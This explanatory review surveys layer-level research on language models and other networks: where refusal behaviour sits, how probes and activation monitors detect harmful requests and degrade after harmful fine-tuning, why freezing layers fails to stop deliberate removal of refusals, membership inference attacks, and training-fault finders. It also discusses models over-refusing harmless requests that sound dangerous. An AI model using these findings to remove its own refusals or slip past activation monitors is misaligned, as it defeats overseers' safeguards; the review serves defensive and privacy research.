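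Part of the explanation may be that cosine similarity and probes measure different things. Suppose a layer gives every harmless question the vector (10, 0.5) and every harmful one (10, −0.5). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.995, so the curves would nearly coincide, but a probe that uses only the second number would separate the questions perfectly.

Zhou and colleagues also read the middle layers with the logit lens. In Llama-2-7b-chat, harmless requests produced words with a positive tone around layers 16 to 24, while harmful requests produced words with a negative tone in the middle layers. Base models did not show this pattern. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones during its original training, and that safety training connects this distinction to a refusal. This explanation fits the probe results better than the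 idea that safety training creates the distinction.

Even a very accurate probe may be detecting something other than harm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes on malicious and harmless requests, then applied them to 100 harmless requests of a kind that models wrongly refuse. The probes classified these much as they classified malicious requests. They may have learned to detect whether a request sounds dangerous, which is easy to mistake for detecting harm if the test set contains no harmless requests that sound dangerous.

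### Changing layers instead of reading them

Researchers have to alter a model to find out which of its layers contribute to refusal. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They used two pairs of models, one with 28 layers per model and the other with 32. They tested each hybrid on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered, so any refusal had to come from the copied weights.

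Copying all the MLP weights transferred much more refusal than copying all the attention weights. In a test of the 28-layer pair, the MLP hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts and the attention hybrid refused 8. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid. MLPs contain several times as many weights as attention in these models, and the experiment did not correct for that.

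The researchers then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, starting with the most useful block and repeatedly adding whichever one helped most. The block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, so the paper concludes that refusal is concentrated there. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because some of the margins were small or zero. On one dataset, five blocks of the 28-layer model tied at 3 refusals out of 30, and every block of the 32-layer model scored zero, so a tie-break based on other safe answers decided the order for the 32-layer model. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23.

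The effect of depth also differed between the two pairs. Zong and colleagues copied half of the network at a time, including attention. In the 28-layer model, the second half transferred more refusal than the first, by 44 to 24 in the larger test. In the 32-layer model, the first half produced 18, 2 and 10 refusals on three sets of 30 prompts, and the second half produced 0, 2 and 0.

The blocks' effects also don't simply add up. Six blocks of the 28-layer model gave 64 refusals of harmful prompts, but adding the seventh lowered this to 61 and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 23 to 33. A block's usefulness seems to depend on which others are present, so a developer can't find the best combination by ranking single blocks.

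Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied two models that accept images as well as text in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*. They blocked a few layers at a time and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Blocking layers 16 to 18 had the largest effect in LLaVA-OneVision, while in Qwen2.5-VL it was layers 12 to 14. They also compared LLaVA-OneVision's activations on 500 harmful and 500 ordinary examples. The two groups began to separate clearly at layer 16 and were furthest apart at layer 17, which agrees with the blocking result. However, the harmful and ordinary examples came from different benchmarks, so they probably differed in style as well as harmfulness.

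Within layers 16 to 18, blocking the MLPs had a larger effect than disrupting attention, as in the weight-copying study. However, the paper says in one passage that blocking the MLPs raised the success rate of harmful requests and in another that it lowered the rate.

Lee and colleagues used activation patching on models that had stopped refusing harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. They replaced one layer's activations with the original model's and looked for the earliest layer at which this restored refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests, while patching layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%. A full patch replaces everything the earlier layers contributed, so this result shows that the later layers can still refuse when they receive the original model's activations, but not that layer 15 makes the decision to refuse.

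| Study | Read or intervened? | Layers it points to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | read activations, then scaled weights | 6–15, depending on the model |
| Zhou and colleagues, probes | read activations | from the first few layers onward |
| Zhou and colleagues, logit lens | read activations | 16–24 in Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Zong and colleagues | copied weights between models | 8–11, mostly in the MLPs |
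| Fu and colleagues | blocked layers and read activations | 12–14 or 16–18, depending on the model |
| Lee and colleagues | patched activations | 47% to 81% of the way through, depending on the model |

Some of these results only appear to conflict, because the experiments measure different things. A request can be recognisable as harmful at layer 3 and affect the model's choice of words at layer 16. Copying weights shows which of the changes made by safety training are enough to produce some refusals in another model. Blocking a layer shows what the model loses without it, which may include abilities unrelated to safety. In most of the interventions, the first few layers matter less than the middle ones, even though probes can already separate harmful from harmless requests in those first layers. None of the results justifies concluding that safety resides in a layer because the requests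 can be separated there.

### Does freezing the layers protect the model?

Lee and colleagues tested whether freezing the published ranges protects safety better than freezing other layers, as it should if safety resides there. They trained the same four models on openly harmful examples. With the published ranges frozen, the share of harmful requests the models refused fell from more than 92% to between 0% and 19%. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave about as much protection.

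This test was harder than the original, which Lee and colleagues say used ordinary instructions or data containing a backdoor. Baek, however, also lists harmful data among the original conditions. The defence may still help with the milder data it was first tested on.

Lee and colleagues also froze ranges of layers chosen from their own patching results, but harmful fine-tuning still removed refusals by changing the layers that remained trainable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which patching restored refusal then moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Patching had correctly located the damage from one training run, but a run with different trainable layers could cause damage elsewhere.

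Counting refusals slightly understates the effect of freezing because it misses safe answers that contain no standard refusal phrase. Across six models, these made up 30% of the frozen models' answers to harmful requests, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. Many restated the request and warned that it was illegal or unethical.

Freezing also worked well against harmful examples that get into the training data by accident. When 5% of the training examples for Llama-3.1-8B were harmful, the model with layers 0 to 17 frozen still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its new task. It refused at most 10% without freezing, and 2% to 6% with the last 18 layers frozen instead. The choice of layers therefore does matter when there is little harmful data. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could reasonably use freezing against accidental contamination, but should not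 rely on it against a customer who wants to remove the refusals.

### Where to put a monitor

The evidence against freezing matters less for a monitor, which only reads activations. On the original Llama-3.1-8B, a probe worked about equally well at all four depths that Lee and colleagues tested, with an AUROC between 0.958 and 0.972, so probe performance gives little basis for choosing a monitor's layer.

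The choice matters much more if someone later fine-tunes the model. Lee and colleagues trained probes on the original models and applied them, unchanged, to the same prompts after harmful fine-tuning. The probes still tended to score harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the scores had shifted so far that the original threshold often failed to separate the two. In 49 of 72 tests, accuracy was 60% or lower, where guessing would give 50%.

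A defender can set a new threshold using only harmless prompts, for example at the score that 5% of them exceed. The table shows the accuracy with the new threshold for three of the models. The test had twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, so a monitor that never flagged a prompt would be 33% accurate.

| Model | 30% of depth | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81–89% | 79–87% | 69–77% | 72–74% |
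| OLMo-2-7B | 96–97% | 88–91% | 72–75% | 63–70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84–94% | 81–92% | 45–73% | 76–83% |

The earlier layers held up better in all three, perhaps because harmful fine-tuning changed them less. These figures are optimistic because the probes were tested on prompts used to train them. On new prompts for Llama, the correction raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) from 60% to 71%. A developer should therefore compare candidate layers on fine-tuned copies of the model and reset the threshold after every update. The test prompts should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since Zhang and colleagues found that these can cause false alarms.

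GAVEL (2026), a rule-based activation detector, could help with such false alarms. It detects narrow elements in the activations, such as making a threat or processing a payment, instead of training one probe for "harmful". A rule raises an alarm when a particular combination of elements occurs, so one alarming element need not be enough. A developer can change a rule without retraining the detector, but the rules can only be as reliable as the detectors for the individual elements.

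*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* describes a method for screening data before training. The method finds layers sensitive to safety and uses their activations to flag training examples likely to make a model less safe. This could catch examples that look harmless to a human reader.

Fu and colleagues corrected activations while the model was running. They found directions in which the middle MLPs' activations vary much more on harmful inputs than on ordinary ones, and removed most of the activation along those directions. On two benchmarks, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 25–40% to below 10%. They reported a 2% to 8% drop in performance on ordinary tasks, which may be too much for some products.

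### Finding components that favour insecure code

A model can also cause harm when it answers an innocent request, for example by writing a program with a security flaw. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responsible for such flaws. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs that the model wrote, covering five kinds of flaw.

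Probes on whole layers of one model distinguished safe from vulnerable code with 71% to 87% accuracy, but the best layer depended on the kind of flaw. It was between 9 and 11 for four of the five kinds, and the last layer for failure to check a website's security certificate properly.

Yan and Yao then looked at attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. This model has 32 in each of its 32 layers. They trained a probe on every head and, separately, tested heads by knockout, which means setting a head's output to zero. For each pair of programs, they calculated

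δ = (average log-probability per token of the safe program) − (the same for the vulnerable program)

with and without the head. The head's effect is

Δ = δ without the head − δ with it

If δ is 0.10 with the head and 0.16 without it, Δ is 0.06. Removing the head made the model favour safe code more, so the head had been pushing the model towards insecure code. A negative Δ means the head had been pushing it towards safe code.

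A head's probe accuracy barely predicted its knockout effect. The rank correlation between the two stayed within 0.072 of zero, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The head with the largest knockout effect for each flaw ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy. The knockout test covered only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024, so heads with even larger effects may have gone untested. This selection could also have lowered the correlation.

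The researchers tested both ways of choosing heads by trying to make the model write safer code. They steered the chosen heads by adding a vector to their outputs. The vector pointed from the average activation on vulnerable code towards the average on safe code. Steering reduced the rate of vulnerable programs by 14.6 percentage points more with heads chosen by knockout than with heads chosen by probe. Steering a whole layer also worked slightly better than steering the heads chosen by probe.

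All of these versions made some programs less likely to work, so Yan and Yao added a second vector, for correctness, at heads chosen by their effect on it. Averaged over the five flaws, the combined method lowered the vulnerability rate by 26.9 points and raised correctness by 7.5 points. For unsafe deserialization, in which a program loads untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code, the rate fell from 64.7% to zero and 94.1% of the programs were correct. That result comes from 51 questions, and zero means that an automatic code scanner found no flaws of this kind.

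## Which layers reveal what a model was trained on?

A model's activations and gradients can also reveal information about its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record, such as a patient's scan, tries to work out whether it was in the training set. If a hospital trained the model only on people with a particular disease, learning that the scan was in the training set reveals the patient's diagnosis. Developers also run these attacks on their own models to measure how much the models leak.

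### The test and its score

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the test as a game:

1. A challenger trains a model on a random set of records.
2. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set (a member) or a new one from the same source (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and guesses which kind it is.

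The attacker usually computes a score for a record and guesses "member" when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the negative of the model's loss on the record. The loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on training records, so a low loss suggests that the record was in the training data.

An attack's average accuracy can be misleading, even when it is above the 50% expected from blind guessing. Suppose attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but only A reliably exposes anyone. On an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, the simple loss attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident,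 only 48% were in the training set. The attack was good at recognising images that were not in the training set, which threatens privacy much less.

They therefore recommend setting the threshold so that very few non-members pass it, say 0.1%, and measuring the share of members that pass. This share, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, was zero for the loss attack.

A low loss is also weak evidence that a record was in the training data if the record is easy. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), from the same paper, corrects for this by training many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checking which group's losses are closer to the target model's. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks. *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that examples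 that are hard to learn are the most exposed, and that this exposure is largely set early in training.

### Why later layers leak more

*Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) measured leakage one layer at a time. The attacker knows some of the training records. They compute a layer's output and gradients for each record, then train a classifier to separate members of the training set from non-members. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when it uses the layer's output. Guessing would give 50%.

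| Data | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 55.12% | 90.10% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50.81% | 64.49% |

The usual explanation is that early layers learn general features, such as edges, which they would have learned from other images of the same kind. Later layers have to produce the right label for each training record, including unusual ones, and can do this by fitting details that appear in only one record.

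Combining layers added little. For example, attacking layers 1, 3 and 4 together was not much better than attacking layer 4 alone. This makes sense because the network computes layer 4's activations from the earlier ones.

The networks were small, and the researchers trained some on too little data to make them vulnerable. They also reported average accuracy rather than the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The difference between layers is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

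Other privacy attacks depend on different layers. In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct training data by using gradients to adjust a dummy input, so hiding the first layer blocks the versions that Mazzone and colleagues considered. In property inference, an attacker tries to learn something about the training data that is unrelated to the model's task. Across four training runs of the same face classifier, the most revealing of five layers for this attack was the fourth in two runs, the second in one and the third in one.

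The network may not store what it memorises in the last layer. Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, replaced individual layers' weights with versions from earlier in training to see which layers the network needed for memorised examples. These were generally not the final layers. Memorisation often depended on about five neurons or channels, spread over various layers. The two findings are compatible because the last layer's output includes the effects of all the layers before it.

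### Does an attacker need to see inside?

In a classifier, the last layer's output is the list of probabilities that many black-box services return. If that layer leaks the most and the others add little, an attacker might not need the weights at all. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that this is true under one main assumption, which is that training produces weights w with probability proportional to

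exp(−(1/T) · Σ ℓ(w, z_i))

The sum covers the training records z_i, ℓ is the loss, and T describes how random the training is. To test a record z, compare the probability of getting w with z in the training set to the probability without it. The terms for the other records appear in both and cancel. Only z's own loss remains, along with a constant that does not depend on w. If z is equally likely to be in or out, and the other training records are known, the chance of membership is

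σ((τ − ℓ(w, z)) / T)

where σ is the same function as in the hand-built network of the first section, and τ is roughly the record's typical loss in models that never saw it. With T = 1, a loss of 0.3 on a record that typically has a loss of 2.3 gives an 88% chance of membership. The same loss on a record whose typical loss is 0.3 gives 50%, which is no information. The weights matter only through the loss, so an attacker who knows τ gains nothing by opening the model.

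Leino and Fredrikson (2019), in *Stolen Memories*, reached the opposite conclusion. One of their face classifiers recognised Tony Blair by his face in test photographs, but relied on a distinctive pink background in one training photograph. An attacker who sees the network using the background has evidence that the photograph was in the training set. A black-box attacker, who sees only the output probabilities, could not distinguish this model from one that gave the same probabilities using only the face. Their white-box attack outperformed earlier black-box ones and was better at identifying training-set members with confidence.

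Researchers disagree about whether the loss captures everything that training leaves behind. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that two sets of weights with the same losses on every record are equally likely, whatever features they use. Leino and Fredrikson treat the choice of features as evidence in itself. White-box access could help in practice even if the assumption held, because a real attacker has to estimate τ and may do it badly.

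Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, argue that the assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network. SGD takes steps of a substantial size, and its randomness depends on the shape of the loss around the final weights. Leaving out small terms, their optimal score is

```
score = ℓ/(1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂)/λ
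I₁ = ‖H⁻¹g‖² / n
I₂ = 2 · (H⁻¹g₀) · (H⁻¹g)
```

Here g is the gradient of the record's loss, g₀ is the gradient from the other training records, and n is the number of records. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves. The constants μ and λ are training settings. Training ends roughly where the gradients of the training records cancel out. If the record was in the training set, g₀ must therefore point the opposite way from g, which makes I₂ negative and raises the score. If it was not, g₀ is close to zero and I₁ lowers the score. The loss alone does not reveal these gradient effects.

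On shopping records, the resulting attack found 13.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 4.7% for LiRA. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it found 7.5%, compared with 1.0% for LiRA. On handwritten digits, LiRA did slightly better. The main tests used tiny networks, with at most 32 hidden units, because the Hessian takes a lot of computation.

The attacker must also know every other training record, since g₀ depends on them, and the attack performs much worse without that knowledge. Suri and colleagues gave a black-box attack the same knowledge to check whether it explained the gain. On a smaller set of shopping records, the white-box attack still had the higher AUROC, 0.79 compared with 0.74. This is good evidence that a developer auditing a model should use its weights, but it is little evidence of how well an outsider could do with the weights and not the data.

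### A current test on image classifiers

Gradients may be more useful than activations for revealing what a model was trained on. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023), a gradient-based test called GLiR was much more reliable than loss-based tests at a 1% false-positive rate, especially after only a few training steps. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before this test. It adjusts random noise until it produces nearly the same activations as the candidate image in chosen layers, then runs GLiR on the resulting image instead of the original.

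The table compares LeakBoost with the best result from four other white-box attacks. The middle columns give the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would find 1%.

| Network and dataset | Best other attack | LeakBoost | AUROC, best other → LeakBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-4, CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.53 → 0.81 |
| ViT-4, CIFAR-100 | 1.5% | 10.6% | 0.62 → 0.84 |
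| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.3% | 20.2% | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.6% | 30.5% | 0.68 → 0.65 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.56 → 0.55 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.64 → 0.59 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.59 → 0.53 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.74 → 0.68 |

The gains are very large for AlexNet and ViT-4 (a small vision transformer) and close to zero for the other two. AlexNet on CIFAR-100 is another example of how averages can be misleading, because LeakBoost had a slightly lower AUROC than the best competing method but found about 20 times as many members.

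For ViT-4, matching early layers gave a weak signal, while middle and late layers gave a much stronger one. Matching all layers was no better than matching the best group, which agrees with the 2024 result.

LeakBoost does not settle the dispute, because Taub and colleagues compared it only with other white-box attacks and not with LiRA. They also chose its settings using 2,000 known members of each model's training set. Their attacker is supposed to have no training examples, so it might choose worse settings.

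### What changes for large language models

LeakBoost provides little evidence about large language models. It adjusts an image in small steps, which is harder to do with text. The networks in its tests also trained for up to 400 epochs (passes through the data), whereas developers often train a language model for only one.

The number of training epochs strongly affects how well membership inference works. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA properly. After one epoch on a typical amount of data, the AUROC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was only 0.55 for the largest model. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUROC from 0.62 to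 0.74.

Some earlier studies reported about 0.8 on language models, but they used text from before the training cutoff as members and later text as non-members. An attack can do well on that test just by recognising newer text.

White-box attacks on language models exist. *AttenMIA* (2026) searches attention patterns for signs that an example was in the training data, and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes memTrace, which also uses hidden states. But outsiders rarely have white-box access to commercial services, as *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes, and many services don't return probabilities either.

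Hiding a commercial language model's layers does not remove the risk, because its text alone can leak some information about its training data. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates word probabilities from a model's written output. On GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku, the method found 42% of members on average at a 5% false-positive rate. That is far better than guessing, but the false-positive rate is 50 times the 0.1% standard.

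### Putting the revealing layers in protected hardware

A company that puts a model on people's phones gives them the model's weights. Many phones have a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the operating system can't read, but it is too small to hold most models. In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) put only the last layer in this environment. For AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, when an attacker guessed that an example was in the training data, the fraction of those guesses that were correct fell from 84.7% to 51.1%, about the same as chance. Hiding the first layers instead made little difference.

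Protecting the last layer added about 3% to the processor time for each prediction. Fitting as many layers as possible into the protected memory added 10% during training and made a single prediction up to ten times slower, though mostly because of set-up work that later predictions would not repeat.

Mazzone and colleagues did something similar with encryption, for organisations that train a model together without sharing data. In one case, training was about four times faster with a single layer encrypted than with all of them encrypted.

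A stronger attack undoes much of the protection. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who also has a public model with the same design. The attacker copies the phone's exposed layers into it, trains this copy on a small number of the protected model's answers, and runs the membership test on the copy. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, the attack was right 53% to 81% of the time against DarkneTZ. The average was about 64%, compared with 70% with no protection and 50% with the whole model hidden.

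The attack works because the company trained every layer on private data before deciding which ones to hide, so the exposed layers also contain private information. Encrypting a single layer could have the same weakness. Hiding the whole model avoids this problem but can make the model 50 times slower.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues' alternative, TEESlice, separates the parts to hide before training. It keeps an unchanged public model outside the protected hardware and small added pieces, trained on the private data, inside it. This brought the attack down to 50% in all 12 cases, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial methods. The phone still shows the model's answers, and TEESlice is not designed to prevent leaks through them.

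## Which layer is at fault when training goes wrong?

A network can also fail without an attacker. Its accuracy may never rise above guessing, or its loss may suddenly become infinite. Measuring each layer often shows where the problem appears, but the cause may be in another layer or in a setting that doesn't belong to any layer, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step).

### Common faults

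Take a network of ten layers with one unit each. Layer k computes z_k = w_k · a_{k−1} + b_k and passes on a_k = σ(z_k), where a_0 is the input. By the chain rule, the gradient for the first layer's weight is

```
∂loss/∂w_1 = ∂loss/∂a_10 · [σ′(z_10) · … · σ′(z_1)] · [w_10 · … · w_2] · a_0
```

The slope of σ is σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)). It is largest at z = 0, where it equals 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the ten slopes in the first bracket multiply to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The last layer's gradient contains only one slope, so if all the weights are 1 and the layers' inputs are of similar size, the first layer's gradient is at least 260,000 times smaller, and the first layer hardly learns. Engineers call this a vanishing gradient. The gradient shrinks much further when z is far from zero. At z = 5 the slope is only 0.0066, and ten such slopes multiply to about 10⁻²².

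ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so the first bracket no longer shrinks, but the second still can. Nine weights of 0.3 multiply the gradient by about 0.00002, while nine weights of 3 multiply it by 19,683, which is an exploding gradient. Plotting the gradient's size against depth reveals both problems.

ReLU can also stop a unit from learning. Its slope is zero for negative inputs, so if one large training step pushes a unit's bias so low that its input is negative for every example, the unit outputs zero and receives no gradient. This "dead" unit can recover only if the outputs of earlier layers change. A whole layer of dead units blocks the gradient to all earlier layers, unless a connection bypasses the layer.

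Some faults produce no strange numbers. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) describes a program whose last layer used ReLU even though the correct outputs could be negative. The network predicted zero for all the negative ones.

Bad initialization can make most of a layer redundant. If every weight in a fully connected network starts at the same value, all the units in a hidden layer compute the same result, receive the same gradient and stay identical, so a layer of 512 units is no more useful than a single unit. Starting weights that are too large or too small can also make gradients explode or vanish.

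Numerical overflow happens when a result is too large for the computer's number format. The usual 32-bit format holds numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and e⁸⁹ is larger than that. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, computes such exponentials, so a careless implementation can divide infinity by infinity and get NaN ("not a number"). Standard libraries avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from every score. Once a NaN reaches the loss, the next training step can spread it to the weights of every layer, so a monitor has to catch the first NaN.

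### A probe at every layer

A layer can have normal gradients and still produce nothing useful. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio showed this with a digit classifier that they deliberately made far too deep, with 128 fully connected layers. To make it trainable, they added a connection that carried the input past the first half of the network. The loss then fell normally, but probes at each layer showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half. Checking for zero weights would have missed the problem, because the weights in that half weren't zero.

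For comparison, they also probed ResNet-50, a successful image classifier. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, rising only once, by one percentage point. Error that stays flat across many layers is a reason to investigate, although even successful models have some layers that add little.

A good probe score doesn't prove that a layer has learned anything. In a small digit classifier with random, untrained weights, the probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. An analyst therefore needs a baseline from probing the same layers before training.

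### How automatic fault finders work

DeepLocalize checks every layer while the network trains. After each batch of examples, it does the following:

1. Going from the first layer to the last, record each layer's output before and after the activation function.
2. Check the loss and accuracy for invalid values, and for a long period without improvement.
3. Going from the last layer to the first, record each layer's weights and the latest changes to them.
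4. Average each set of numbers from steps 1 and 3. Treat the average as a fault if it is infinite or NaN, if it has been exactly zero too often, or if it hasn't changed in the last 50 batches.
5. Stop at the first fault and report the layer and the stage, such as "error before activation, layer 2".

Wardat and colleagues tested it on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It detected 34 of the faults and located 21. Three monitors built into Keras, which track only loss and accuracy, together detected 32 but located none. Recording every layer therefore helped mainly with locating faults, and it took about ten times as long on average.

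*DeepFD* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2022) replaces fixed thresholds with learned ones. It records 20 quantities during training, including the loss, the weights, and signs of dead ReLUs and vanishing gradients, and computes eight statistics for each, giving 160 features. Three classifiers, trained on programs with deliberately inserted faults, use these features to choose among five fault types: the loss function, the optimizer (the rule for updating weights), the activation function, the learning rate, and too few passes through the data. DeepFD then searches the program for the lines that control the suspected setting. It reports lines of code instead of a layer because developers can act on them more easily.

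DeepFD diagnosed 52% of 58 real faulty programs and located the fault in 42%, compared with 27% and 23% for the best earlier tools. Identifying any one of a program's faults counted as a success, and more than half of the programs had several kinds of fault.

UMLAUT checks the code and monitors the training run, using ten rules of thumb. In a study with 15 participants, Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021) found that people fixed significantly more bugs with it than without it. According to Cao and colleagues, however, it flags any network whose last layer doesn't use softmax, even when another function is appropriate.

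*Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2021) presents Neuralint, a tool that checks a deep learning program for faults without training the network. Neuralint converts the program into a graph of its layers and settings, then checks the graph against 23 rules. The rules cover mistakes such as pairing the last layer's activation function with an incompatible loss. In the paper's tests, Neuralint found 70.5% of the known problems and raised no false alarms. It can't detect faults that appear only when the network runs.

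### When the wrong layer gets the blame

Cao and colleagues give an example of how identifying a layer as faulty can mislead. A small program from Stack Overflow was stuck at about 50% accuracy because of its learning rate, its loss function and too little training. DeepLocalize reported an error in the gradient of layer 3, where the symptom appeared. DeepFD identified all three causes and also listed the activation functions as a possible cause. Accuracy reached 100% after repairs based on DeepFD's report.

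Wardat and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In one of their own test programs, the learning rate was 0.1 instead of the correct 0.001, but DeepLocalize reported a fault in layer 2. They explain that an operation in one layer can affect neighbouring layers.

Crashes are misleading in the same way. A common kind occurs when a layer receives an array of numbers with the wrong dimensions. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) reports that in 94.2% of 120 such cases, the program failed somewhere other than the source of the error. Tracing the dimensions backwards through the program found the source in 82.5% of cases. A developer should likewise treat the layer a tool names as the place to start searching.

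### Comparing the tools

Each of these tools did well in its developers' own tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues independently compared them in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025). They kept only nine of DeepFD's 58 real programs, after checking that each matched its original source, that the fault was reproducible and that the published fix helped. They added 13 programs with one injected fault each.

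The researchers replaced DeepLocalize with its successor, DeepDiagnosis, because DeepLocalize's reports were too vague to match to a specific fault. They also gave GPT-4 each program's code and asked it to list the likely faults.

| Tool | Injected faults found | Average share of real faults found | Average share of reported faults that were correct | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
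| DeepFD | 4 of 13 | 30% | 19% | 271 seconds |
| DeepDiagnosis | 3 of 13 | 4% | 18% | 6 seconds |
| Neuralint | 4 of 13 | 8% | 23% | 9 seconds |
| UMLAUT | 4 of 13 | 7% | 20% | 44 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 13 of 13 | 62% | 39% | 15 seconds |

DeepFD is slow because it trains every program 20 times. GPT-4 did far better than the specialised tools, although it was given no activations or gradients. For common mistakes in short programs, reading the code seems to work better than monitoring the layers.

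GPT-4 had some advantages that might not carry over to a company's private code. The real faults came from public Stack Overflow posts, which could have been in its training data. The injected faults were in programs for popular practice datasets, whose usual settings may also have been in that data. It also gave six or seven answers per program, many of them general advice. However, GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably do better.

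A fault can have more than one correct diagnosis. For example, more training may make up for a learning rate that is too low. Kim and colleagues looked for alternative fixes by changing one setting at a time and retraining, and found some for 18 of the 22 faults. When they accepted any of these as correct, the average share of faults found rose from 31% to 61% for DeepFD, from 22% to 39% for Neuralint, and from 84% to 91% for GPT-4. This scoring is probably too generous, because it compares each answer with whichever fix is most similar. Two faults had more than 200 alternatives, so even random guesses would have scored higher this way.

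The study also compared ways of repairing 30 faulty programs. AutoTrainer, which watches for problems such as exploding gradients and dead ReLUs and then tries standard remedies, significantly improved 10 of them. Trying random settings improved 17, and GPT-4 improved 28. AutoTrainer could run on only 21 of the programs, but its layer measurements still don't seem to have given it much advantage.

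### Programs the tools have never seen

A newer tool, DEFault, combines measurements from training with features of the code. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that it detected about 94% of 52 real faulty programs and diagnosed about 63%. The paper's lead author later tested whether learned fault finders like DEFault work on unfamiliar programs.

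In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) collected 5,542 training runs with injected faults from 38 programs. The usual test splits each program's runs between the classifier's training and test sets. A stricter test uses only programs that are absent from the training set. A simple classifier choosing among four fault types had a balanced accuracy of 47% in the usual test and 28% in the stricter one, where guessing would give 25%. With the features and original classifiers of DeepFD and DEFault, accuracy fell from above 65% to 32%.

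The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the programs. A classifier given the same measurements could identify which of the 38 programs a run came from with 62% accuracy, compared with less than 3% for guessing. Jahan also shuffled the fault labels among each program's runs, so that the measurements no longer matched the faults. With six fault types, accuracy in the usual test fell only from 47% to 41%. If most of a program's runs have the same kind of fault, recognising the program is often enough to get the right answer.

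Jahan tested how well a classifier could spot training runs with a large gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data. Statistics on each layer's activations made the classifier worse on programs it had not seen. Its AUROC on those programs was 0.63 with all the measurements, 0.70 without the activation statistics, and 0.81 with only loss and accuracy. An average activation of 3 may be normal in one network and alarming in another, so it makes more sense to compare a layer with the same layer in a healthy run of the same program.

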